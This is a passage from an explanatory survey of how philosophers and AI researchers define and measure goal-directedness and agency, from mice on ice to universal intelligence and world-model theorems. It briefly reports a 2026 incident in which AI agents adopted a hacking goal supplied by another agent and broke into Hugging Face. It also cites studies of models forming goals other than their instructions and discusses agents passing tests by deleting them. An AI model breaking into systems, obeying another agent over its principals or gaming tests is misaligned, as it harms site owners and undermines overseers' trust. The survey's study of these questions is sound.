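The philosopher Shea distinguishes outcome-directedness from goal-directedness in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*. Outcome-directedness is a pattern in behavior, and both machines have it. Goal-directedness, in his narrower sense, also requires real internal representations that produce the behavior, which only the machine with the map seems to have.

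Shea argues that an account based on internal representations needs a further condition, which he calls coherence. An agent's actions should not keep undermining what its other actions are trying to achieve. His example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of his friends, and has to weigh these wants against each other in a fairly stable way. A vacuum cleaner that represents two goals, a clean floor and a full battery, could fail to do this. It might head for the charger, turn back toward some dirt just before arriving, and repeat this until its battery died.

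Purely behavioral accounts don't need this extra condition, because on those accounts we would hardly attribute a goal to such a machine. But if we only listed the goals represented inside it, we would see nothing wrong. Shea therefore treats mechanisms for coherence as a separate dimension along which systems can be more or less like agents, and he thinks systems need these mechanisms more as their machinery for pursuing goals becomes more complex.

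The objective that people design or train a system to meet is distinct from any goal that the system itself has. A calculator meets its designers' objective of giving correct answers, but this doesn't show that it has a goal of its own. In an interview with AIhub, Sutton calls reward a modern way to formulate a goal. Reward describes the objective of training well, but the trained system may not end up with the same goal.

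Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot by rewarding it for taking parcels to the loading door, which is green. The company then moves the robot to a warehouse where the loading door is gray and the storeroom door is green, and the robot takes the parcels to the storeroom. The company's objective hasn't changed, but the robot's behavior now fits the goal of reaching a green door much better than the goal of reaching a loading door. We couldn't have learned which description was better by watching the robot in the first warehouse, because the loading door there was also the green door.

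### Changing what the actions do

The robot's behavior became informative only when its surroundings changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea, proposing that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

One of their examples is a company that sets its price to maximize profit. If the company knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different price. Another is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. No other rock could stop the water better, but if the pipe were wider, this rock would not adapt. Someone who considered only what the rock actually does could wrongly conclude that it has the objective of blocking the pipe.

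To make the test precise, Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are therefore:

- if it chooses right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
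- if it chooses left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse should choose right. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips the opposite way three times out of four, the two chances swap, and the mouse should choose left to end up on the right. A mouse that only heads toward the smell of cheese will keep choosing right. A mouse that learns to choose left is adapting to the effects of its choices, which is the kind of evidence the test requires.

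The experimenter must give the mouse a chance to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest changing the ice for a long series of trials, so that the mouse can learn from earlier ones. If the ice changed in a single trial without warning, even a mouse that wanted cheese would choose wrongly.

Wooldridge's thermostat does worse than the mouse. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit, and the room is at 18 degrees when it should be at 20. The sensor signals "too cold", so the thermostat switches the unit on. The room gets colder, the signal stays the same, and the unit keeps running. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

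With the heater in place, the feedback was negative, but with the cooler, each response makes the error larger. So on the 1943 account by Rosenblueth and colleagues, the purpose belongs to the thermostat and heater together, since replacing the heater did not change the thermostat itself.

Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But we should be careful about how much we infer from this, because a plumber who used the rock to block the pipe would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. The rock and the plumber together therefore also count as an agent, but we learn nothing new about rocks from that.

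The lesson is more useful when the creation process is a machine. In reinforcement learning, engineers often freeze the policy after training. If we then swap the effects of two buttons in a game, the frozen policy will generally keep pressing the same buttons as before, so it fails the test. But training would have produced a different policy in the changed game, so the training process and its product together pass. Likewise, the finished warehouse robot did not respond when the company moved the loading door, but its training process would have.

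However, adapting a policy is hard to distinguish from following a more complicated one. Suppose engineers train a program on many games in which the buttons swap at random. It may learn a fixed policy of pressing a button, seeing what happens, and choosing accordingly for the rest of the game. If we treat each game as a single trial, the policy hasn't changed, but if we treat each press as a trial, the program has learned something from the first one. We have to decide what counts as a trial before we can tell whether the program meets the definition.

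The test can still reveal mistakes that a simpler analysis would miss. Some researchers worried that a content recommendation system might push people toward extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build such models from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the system's recommendations. By their test, the system may still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

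Kenton and colleagues' notion of agency is fairly undemanding. A mouse on the ice can pass their test with little planning. They contrast their notion with Richard Ngo's, which requires self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility.

### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

The test for adaptation gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead give a score. They start from Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal is justified when it helps us predict, and they measure how much it helps. Their method has four steps:

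1. Choose which of the system's outputs to treat as decisions, and a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For every level of success the system could have, find the most random policy that achieves that level. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does.
3. Among these model policies, choose the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

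For a single decision with n possible actions, the score is

max over q of E[ log q(action | observation) − log(1/n) ]

Here q is any of the model policies from the second step, and E is the average over what the system observes and does. If there are several decisions, we add up their contributions.

A mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model policy also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, its average score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72. A random guess scores log₂ ½ = −1, which is 0.28 bits lower. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give a difference of 0.19.

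| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| always | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| never | 1 |

The bottom half of the table is correct, because a mouse that avoids the cheese every time is no more likely to be moving at random than one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give a negative score to anything that does worse than random, though they leave this out for simplicity.

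MacDermott and colleagues interpret the mouse's score of 0.28 as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, so it doesn't mean that the mouse has 28% of a goal. Over 100 separate trials, this evidence would typically add up to about 28 bits, so the mouse's choices would be over 200 million times more probable on the cheese-seeking model than on random movement. Larger problems also allow higher scores (ten two-way choices can yield up to 10 bits), so we can't directly compare scores from tasks of different sizes.

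We often don't know which utility function to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues test a class of functions and report the highest score. This is easy for the mouse because only three functions need testing: one that prefers cheese, one that prefers no cheese, and one that is indifferent. Any other function is one of these multiplied by a positive constant or with a constant added, which doesn't change the score.

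With richer classes of utility functions, we risk finding a goal in everything. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues define the utility functions over outcomes, such as where the cheese ends up, and leave out the system's own actions. When they represent the class by a neural network, their search may miss the best function, so the resulting score is only a lower bound.

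They tested the method on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the traveler toward it. As they made the traveler act more randomly, its score fell toward zero, both for the reward they had set and for the best function the search could find. They then kept the traveler's policy optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the original reward fell, because reaching a big target is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best function stayed higher, because the traveler always headed for the nearest target squares, and a goal of reaching just those squares predicted its path better than the goal it had been set.

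So the highest-scoring goal may not be one that anybody gave the system, and it may not be the system's final goal either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through certain intermediate steps, it will seem at least as goal-directed toward those steps as toward the outcome. If the mouse can get the cheese only by standing in a particular square, we can't tell from its score whether its final goal is the cheese or the square.

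The ball in the valley is also a problem for this measure. Suppose we treat its direction as a decision among four options, only one of which leads downhill, and try a utility function that assigns higher values to lower places. The ball goes downhill every time, so it scores 2 bits, the maximum for four options. Dennett's comparison excluded the ball because mechanics predicts its path at least as well as a goal does. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal only with random guessing, so their score doesn't exclude the ball. To exclude it, we have to decide beforehand that its direction isn't a decision, and the measure provides no criterion for that.

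MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure describes a system only in the conditions tested. In the first warehouse, the robot would score equally well for "loading door" and "green door". They suggest that changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit. The two methods therefore work better together, because the score measures how well a goal predicts the system's behavior and the intervention tests whether it still does when conditions change.

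### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticize measures based on a system's behavior and measures based on its internal workings.

In one of their technical objections to the behavioral measure, they imagine the mouse in a grid without cheese, where every path is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. But they recognize in a footnote that the mouse would score zero. Zero seems right for a measure of evidence, since a grid without cheese gives us no evidence about whether a mouse likes cheese.

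Their questions about exactly what the goal is are harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only later? Would mozzarella do? Each question describes a slightly different goal. An experiment that separates two of these goals may leave many others open, and we can't test them all.

The calculation is harder when other systems are present. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each able to see what the other does. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on how the other chooses, and the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. AI systems that deal with people and with one another are in much the same position.

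Looking inside the system avoids some of these problems but raises others. Rajcic and Søgaard note that different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behavior, so a sign of a goal in one system may not indicate a goal in another. The goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. The paper also cites El-Gaby and colleagues, who found mouse brain activity that tracks progress through a task. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, a mouse with such activity can reach the goal without representing it explicitly.

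Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained probes, programs that predict from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task the network had learned. Once there were enough networks for reliable statistics, the probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

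That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment. Sorting points into two groups isn't much like pursuing a goal. And if we ran one of the networks on data from both tasks, we could presumably often tell which task it had learned, so its weights probably contain that information even though the probes didn't find it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the result may reflect the limits of the probes. The experiment shows that reading goals from raw weights can be hard even in tiny networks. It is weaker evidence about probes that read a network's activity while it works, which Xu and Rivera used in 2024.

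Researchers who measure behavior can accept much of the criticism and keep measuring. MacDermott and colleagues already grant that their score depends heavily on the choice of variables. But researchers who choose the same variables, utility functions and test conditions will get the same score, so the result isn't simply a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating such measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit.

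In reply, researchers who look inside systems can start from a mechanism they understand in one system and check whether changing it changes the behavior, without expecting to find the same mechanism elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine the approaches by trying utility functions that depend on a network's internal states.

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe many agents interacting in realistic simulations, and to look for features such as persistence without first specifying a goal. They also mention a good objection, which is that people keep finding new uses for AI agents, so a simulation that is realistic today may soon be out of date. An observer who looks for persistence still has to say what the agent persists in doing, which brings back at least part of the question about goals.

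### Do language models have goals?

A language model's only direct output is text, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring its goal-directedness toward that text would not be very insightful. We need to measure it toward an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a faulty program now works.

Even then, a model that doesn't repair the program may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt and colleagues try to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They first estimate a model's abilities in controlled settings. They then calculate how well the model would do on a task if it made the best use of those abilities, and compare its actual performance with that result.

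Suppose a model finds 90% of faults when we ask only for the fault, and repairs 90% of the faults we point out. If it used both abilities fully, and successes at the two steps were independent, it should repair about 81% of faulty programs when it has to do both. If it repairs only 50%, it may not be directing its abilities fully at the task. But combining the steps may also require an ability we didn't test, such as keeping track of a long file. The gap is evidence about goal-directedness only to the extent that we have ruled this out.

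Other researchers have read the reasoning that models write down as they work. Rajcic and Søgaard cite studies in which these logs suggest that models formed goals different from their instructions. They object that people have to interpret the logs, and that it is uncertain how often models would behave the same way outside the experiment.

Such logs mattered in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent, not a human, supplied it. According to Levine, investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents worked out how to break in. The agents could have had several further goals, such as stealing data or testing the site's defenses. Transcripts could help show which goal they had, but the agents wrote that text about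 themselves. Levine notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so transcripts may become less useful as evidence.

Levine uses the incident to answer people who say that software cannot have goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. He agrees with them about calculators and compilers. But he thinks the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents, since even the operator of an agent that books the wrong flight will ask what it was trying to do. This is a good reason to use the stance, but it doesn't show that agents have goals unless we also accept Dennett's view that having a goal just means being predictable in this way. Someone who thinks goals require internal representations, as in Shea's narrower sense, would first want evidence that agents have them.

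*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map ranks low on these capacities, as does a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to settle on a reef. Both still differ fundamentally from a grain of sand in a current, even one that happens to move the same way, because they use information and their own resources to accomplish something.

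In a July 2026 update, Chai and Railton say that a language model by itself can act only in response to prompts, but that agents built on such models can do more. When someone asks an agent for a movie ticket, it may check the showtimes, read reviews, consider what the person has liked before, and buy the ticket. Chai and Railton say that, for now, humans mostly set the end goals of these systems, while the systems form their own sub-goals and plans.

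*Goal-Directed Agency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Orange Pill Wiki, is more skeptical. It argues that agency depends on a feedback loop, not on intelligence or skill with language. The entry discusses the psychologist Michael Tomasello's example of a thermostat, which senses the temperature, compares it with a target, acts, and senses the result. A language model in its standard deployment waits for input and produces output, which a human then judges. By this argument, the thermostat is closer to being an agent than the language model is.

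The argument applies to a chatbot that answers one question and stops, but not in the same way to an agent that runs tools in a loop. An agent repairing a program, for example, runs the tests, reads the errors, and tries again, which Rosenblueth and colleagues would call feedback. The entry therefore disagrees with Chai and Railton about such agents less than it first appears, because both distinguish a model that only responds from a system that acts and checks the result.

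We could also give the repairing agent the test that the thermostat failed, by secretly swapping two of its commands so that "save" restores the old version of a file and "restore" saves the new one. An agent that notices its repairs disappearing and switches to the other command has adapted to a change in what its actions do. One that keeps using "save" fails as the thermostat with the cooler did. To learn whether the agent is trying to repair the program or only to make the tests pass, we would need a different change, such as making it possible to pass a test by deleting it.

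## Can one mathematical definition cover every possible system?

We can test a program-repair agent by swapping two of its commands, and a mouse by changing the ice under its feet, but neither test works on the other system. A mathematical definition might cover both if it mentions only what all such systems have in common. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) attempted such a definition for intelligence. They began with an informal one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned each part into mathematics.

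### A score across all computable environments

The agent is a policy, written π. At each step the environment, written μ, sends it an observation and a reward, a number indicating how good the current situation is. The agent then sends back an action. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. This single goal can cover many different tasks, because an environment can reward anything, much as a trainer can give a dog treats for any trick.

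One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are strongly biased, a player who keeps count can detect the bias and do better by changing the guess.

Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" consists of every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

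They measure simplicity by K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, its universal intelligence is

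Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude learning program scores higher. It keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well humans would do, since much of the human brain is specialized for information from the human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the top score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

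Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the score is computable only asymptotically, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. They compare defining intelligence to defining randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all.

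The definition is very broad, since π can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. But someone has to connect the system to the environments. Wooldridge's thermostat receives one of two signals and has no input for reward. If an environment can send ten different observations, we have to decide which ones the thermostat receives as "too cold", and its score may depend on that choice.

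The weights are also open to criticism. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. We can agree that a more intelligent agent succeeds in more kinds of environment without agreeing on how much each kind should count.

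### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. Suppose there are just two environments, each with a left and a right button. "Repeat" rewards an agent for pressing the same button as last time, and "Alternate" rewards it for pressing the other one. An agent that always presses left gets the full reward of 1 in Repeat and 0 in Alternate. These rewards are reversed for an agent that switches buttons every time.

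In language A, which has a built-in command for "same as before", the shortest program for Repeat takes 3 bits and the shortest for Alternate takes 5. In language B, which has a built-in command for "different from before", Repeat takes 5 bits and Alternate takes 3.

| Agent | Score in language A | Score in language B |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031 |
| Switches every time | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 |

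Although neither agent has changed, the first is four times as intelligent as the second in language A and a quarter as intelligent in language B.

Legg and Hutter knew that a change of language could alter the ranking. They found some reassurance in the fact that any program in one language can run in another if we add a translator of fixed length, so K never changes by more than a constant. But a small change in length makes a large difference to the weights. If lengths change by at most 2 bits, as they do here, each score can change by a factor of up to 4, so an agent must score over 16 times as much as its rival to be sure of keeping its lead. If lengths can change by 100 bits, it must score over 2^200 times as much, which makes the guarantee practically useless.

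Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used a version of the measure with a somewhat wider class of environments. They proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, we can choose a language that brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. For doing nothing, we can use an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. We can design a language in which this environment has a very short program and therefore an enormous weight. The choice of language can also hurt AIXI. If we build it with one language and test it with another, its score can be as close as we like to the minimum.

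A system that only predicts recovers from starting with a strange language. It makes some extra mistakes, but it sees what happens and corrects itself, so the number of extra mistakes has a fixed limit. But an agent that expects disaster if it moves will stay still, and so never finds out that moving is safe.

Such languages seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should consider them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. We could require that the language have short translators to and from some reference language, but then we would have to choose the reference language. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if we use only simple languages, which may be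 true, but they did not prove it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of language.

### What a utility function does and doesn't show

Legg and Hutter give the agent its goal through the reward signal. Economists often work in the other direction, starting with an agent's preferences and deriving a utility function from them. The classic result is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which Levine presents as one reason to expect agents to maximize utility. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. The agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

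- completeness: it can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N;
- continuity: small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse its preferences;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them it prefers.

If it satisfies all four, there is a utility function u such that

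L is at least as good as M if and only if Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω)

where L(ω) and M(ω) are the probabilities that the lotteries give to the outcome ω.

Suppose Anna prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. We can set u(coffee) = 1 and u(water) = 0. If she doesn't mind whether she gets tea for certain or a 70% chance of coffee with a 30% chance of water, then u(tea) = 0.7. We can now predict a choice she has never faced. An even chance of coffee or tea is worth 0.85 to her, so she should prefer it to an 80% chance of coffee with a 20% chance of water, which is worth 0.8.

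We could have chosen numbers other than 0 and 1, because any function au + b, where a is positive, represents the same preferences as u. So we can't conclude from these numbers that Anna wants coffee more than someone else does.

The theorem doesn't show that real systems satisfy the axioms, but Levine gives a reason why many might. If Anna also preferred water to coffee, she would pay a little to trade water for tea, tea for coffee, and coffee for water, and would end up with water again and less money. Competition may therefore eliminate agents with such preferences. But this requires someone to offer the trades. Otherwise, a system with inconsistent preferences can survive for a long time.

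The theorem doesn't show that a system satisfying the axioms contains or calculates anything like a utility function. It also can't distinguish agents from other systems, because we can write a utility function for almost any behavior. A rock on a hillside maximizes expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it does what it actually does, and 0 to all others. If a system behaves at random, we can assign the same utility to every outcome, so that every action maximizes expected utility.

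Saying that a system "maximizes a utility function" therefore rules out some behavior only if we first restrict what counts as an outcome. No utility function fits Anna's circular trades if the outcomes are coffee, tea and water, but one does if we count "tea offered in place of water" and "tea offered in place of coffee" as separate outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues imposed a restriction of this kind when they left a system's own actions out of the utility function. That restriction, which doesn't come from the theorem, gives their measure its content.

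### Utility maximizers and active predictors

Levine compares the utility maximizer with a second mathematical description of an agent, the active predictor, which comes from theoretical neuroscience. Both have a world-model, an account of which observations each hidden state of the world produces and how actions change that state. Both also have a belief about the current state. The utility maximizer updates this belief exactly, using Bayes's rule for revising probabilities. That takes a great deal of computation when there are many possible states, so the active predictor picks the best approximation from a limited family of beliefs.

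The larger difference is in how each picture represents a goal. The utility maximizer has a utility function u over complete histories and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The active predictor has a goal distribution g, which gives a high probability to the observations it would like to receive. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), which is large if g gives x a low probability. The predictor chooses a policy with a low value of

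(expected surprise, added up over time) − (expected information about the hidden state, added up over time)

Suppose an agent wants a warm room, and its goal distribution gives "warm" a probability of 0.8 and "cold" 0.2. With logarithms to base 2, the surprise is 0.32 bits for warm and 2.32 bits for cold. The room will be warm with probability 0.9 if the agent switches the heating on and 0.3 if it doesn't. Its expected surprise is therefore 0.52 bits with the heating on (0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 2.32) and 1.72 bits with it off. Ignoring information for now, the agent should switch the heating on.

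We can write the same goal as a utility function by setting u(x) = log g(x), which gives −0.32 for warm and −2.32 for cold. Adding 2.32 to both doesn't change any choice, and it makes warm worth 2 and cold 0. The expected utility is then 1.8 with the heating on and 0.6 with it off. Turning the heating on is better by 1.2 in both calculations.

Utility maximizers and active predictors differ in how they value information. Suppose an agent can look behind a door, but nothing it learns can affect any later choice, and whatever it might see is equally desirable. A utility maximizer is indifferent to looking, since it values information only as a means to something else. An active predictor looks, because the formula it follows gives information value in itself. Levine describes this as a substitute that takes less computation than the planning an exact utility maximizer would use to determine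 when information is worth having.

Levine's translation also covers only goals about observations. A vacuum cleaner with such a goal could again reach it if tape covered its dirt sensor, whereas a utility function could depend on how clean the floor actually is.

Someone still has to supply the goal distribution g in this formula, so the active predictor doesn't explain goals through prediction alone, although people sometimes present it that way. An agent that simply minimized surprise relative to its own predictions could do very well by sitting in a dark, quiet room. The goal distribution helps to prevent this by making some predictable situations undesirable. So g does the same job as u, and we can't learn from either what makes a goal the agent's own.

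### One behavior, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't discover an agent's goal by watching it, however closely, without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. We observe only the policy p(R).

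Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. To see what this means, consider a chess program that wins nearly all its games. Here are three accounts of it:

| What it wants | How it decides |
|---|---|
| To make exactly the moves it makes | it picks the best move for that goal |
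| To avoid exactly those moves | it picks the worst move for that goal |
| Nothing | it makes those moves regardless |

All three accounts predict every move correctly. So do the usual account, that the program wants to win and plays well, and its opposite, that the program wants to lose and is very bad at losing. Watching more games won't help us choose between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the system would do in every situation.

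Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that simplicity doesn't exclude the odd accounts, although most people would reject them as too complicated. If we measure complexity by program length, as Legg and Hutter do, we can build each account in the table from the policy itself with a few extra instructions, so these accounts are among the simplest that fit. Reversing two signs turns "wants to win and plays well" into "wants to lose and plays badly" and adds very little length.

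The account of a human being that we would accept is probably much longer. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this account is much longer, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since we could invent one in which our preferred account is a program one symbol long.

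An assumption about the planner, the reward function or both would settle the matter. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. This excludes the chess program that wants to lose, but it goes wrong when mistakes are systematic. If a student puts off an essay every evening until the night before the deadline, we would have to conclude that she likes writing under pressure, even if she hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for weaker assumptions that allow for biases and still exclude the absurd accounts. They call these assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them.

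Looking inside the system can help, since a program that searches for checkmate evidently chooses its moves based on a goal. But looking inside may not help with the reversed signs, because a programmer can write the same search as maximizing a score or minimizing a cost. Whether we call the number a score or a cost depends on what we already think the program is for.

A definition that requires an objective can still hold given this result, but only if it includes or borrows a standard for what counts as pursuing an objective competently. Without that standard, two people who accept the same definition and watch the same behavior can attribute opposite goals to the system, and neither would be making an error.

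### When an agent must have a model of its world

A definition of agents can imply properties that it doesn't state. Jonathan Richens and his colleagues define agents by what they can achieve, and prove that agents who meet this definition must have a model of their environment. Bent instead makes this part of her definition, which requires an agent to keep a representation of its environment.

The first of their results, which Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024, concerns an agent that makes a decision whose effect on its score we know. According to Levine, the decision must affect the score directly, without changing the parts of the environment that also affect the score. Experimenters alter the environment in many ways and sometimes hide information from the agent. They tell the agent which change they have made, and it must still choose almost as well as possible every time. For almost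 all such decision problems, the agent's choices then determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to the score. If the choices are perfect, the model is exact.

Levine illustrates the method with an agent choosing between two treatments. Treatment A works only on patients with a hidden condition, and treatment B works only on patients without it. Experimenters vary the share of patients with the condition and find that the agent switches from B to A when the share reaches 40%. At that point the treatments must look equally good to the agent, so 0.4 times A's success rate among the patients it can help equals 0.6 times B's. If B cures 60% of the patients it can help, the agent is behaving as if A cures 90% of the patients it can help.

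The second result covers goals that take many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a policy that takes a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The conditions are:

- the environment has finitely many states, and its probabilities don't change over time;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and observes the state fully;
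- its policy is deterministic;
- for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The last condition concerns only the agent's competence. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which they say current AI agents violate.

If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, we can recover an estimate from the policy whose error is at most

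√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method is to give the agent either-or goals. Take a robot on the icy floor, where a step to the right succeeds 75% of the time. In a simplified version, we give it the goal of succeeding either more than k times in 100 attempts or at most k times, and its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. It should choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches when k is about 75, we can infer that it is acting on a probability of about 0.75.

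With δ = 0.1, the bound for this step is as follows:

| Longest sequence of sub-goals | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0.065 |
| 1,001 | 0.020 |

An agent that can handle longer sequences must therefore have a more accurate model, but it can still be ignorant of rare events. If a step has a probability of only 0.001, the bound for 101 sub-goals is about 0.005, nearly five times that probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, its policy may reveal nothing useful about these probabilities. Such an agent can act perfectly by knowing which action is best, without knowing how good that action is.

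These theorems cover far fewer systems than Legg and Hutter's formula. A thermostat has no input for new goals, so the second theorem doesn't apply to it. Few real environments meet the conditions exactly, since some changes, such as breaking a vase, can't be undone. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that don't observe everything. Richens and colleagues also report recovering accurate models from agents that fell well short of the required competence.

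Richens and colleagues show that the policy "contains" a model in the sense that it has all the information needed to reconstruct one. They don't show that the agent stores a map and consults it. An immense table of goals, histories and actions would also meet the conditions, so it would "contain" a model in this sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as surprisingly ambiguous, since people also use it for video generators and learned simulators. The theorem alone doesn't show that an agent has goals in Shea's narrower sense.

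Both theorems also assume that we know the agent's goal, so they don't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann, who assume that we know the environment and ask about the goal. Levine notes that if we know neither, the same behavior fits many combinations of a model and a goal, as it did when the vacuum cleaner moved to square B.

### Does agency depend on a frame?

A score depends on a language, and an inferred goal depends on assumptions about rationality. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues claim more generally that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. They start from four properties that an agent must have, based largely on Barandiaran and colleagues' review, and argue that each depends on a choice.

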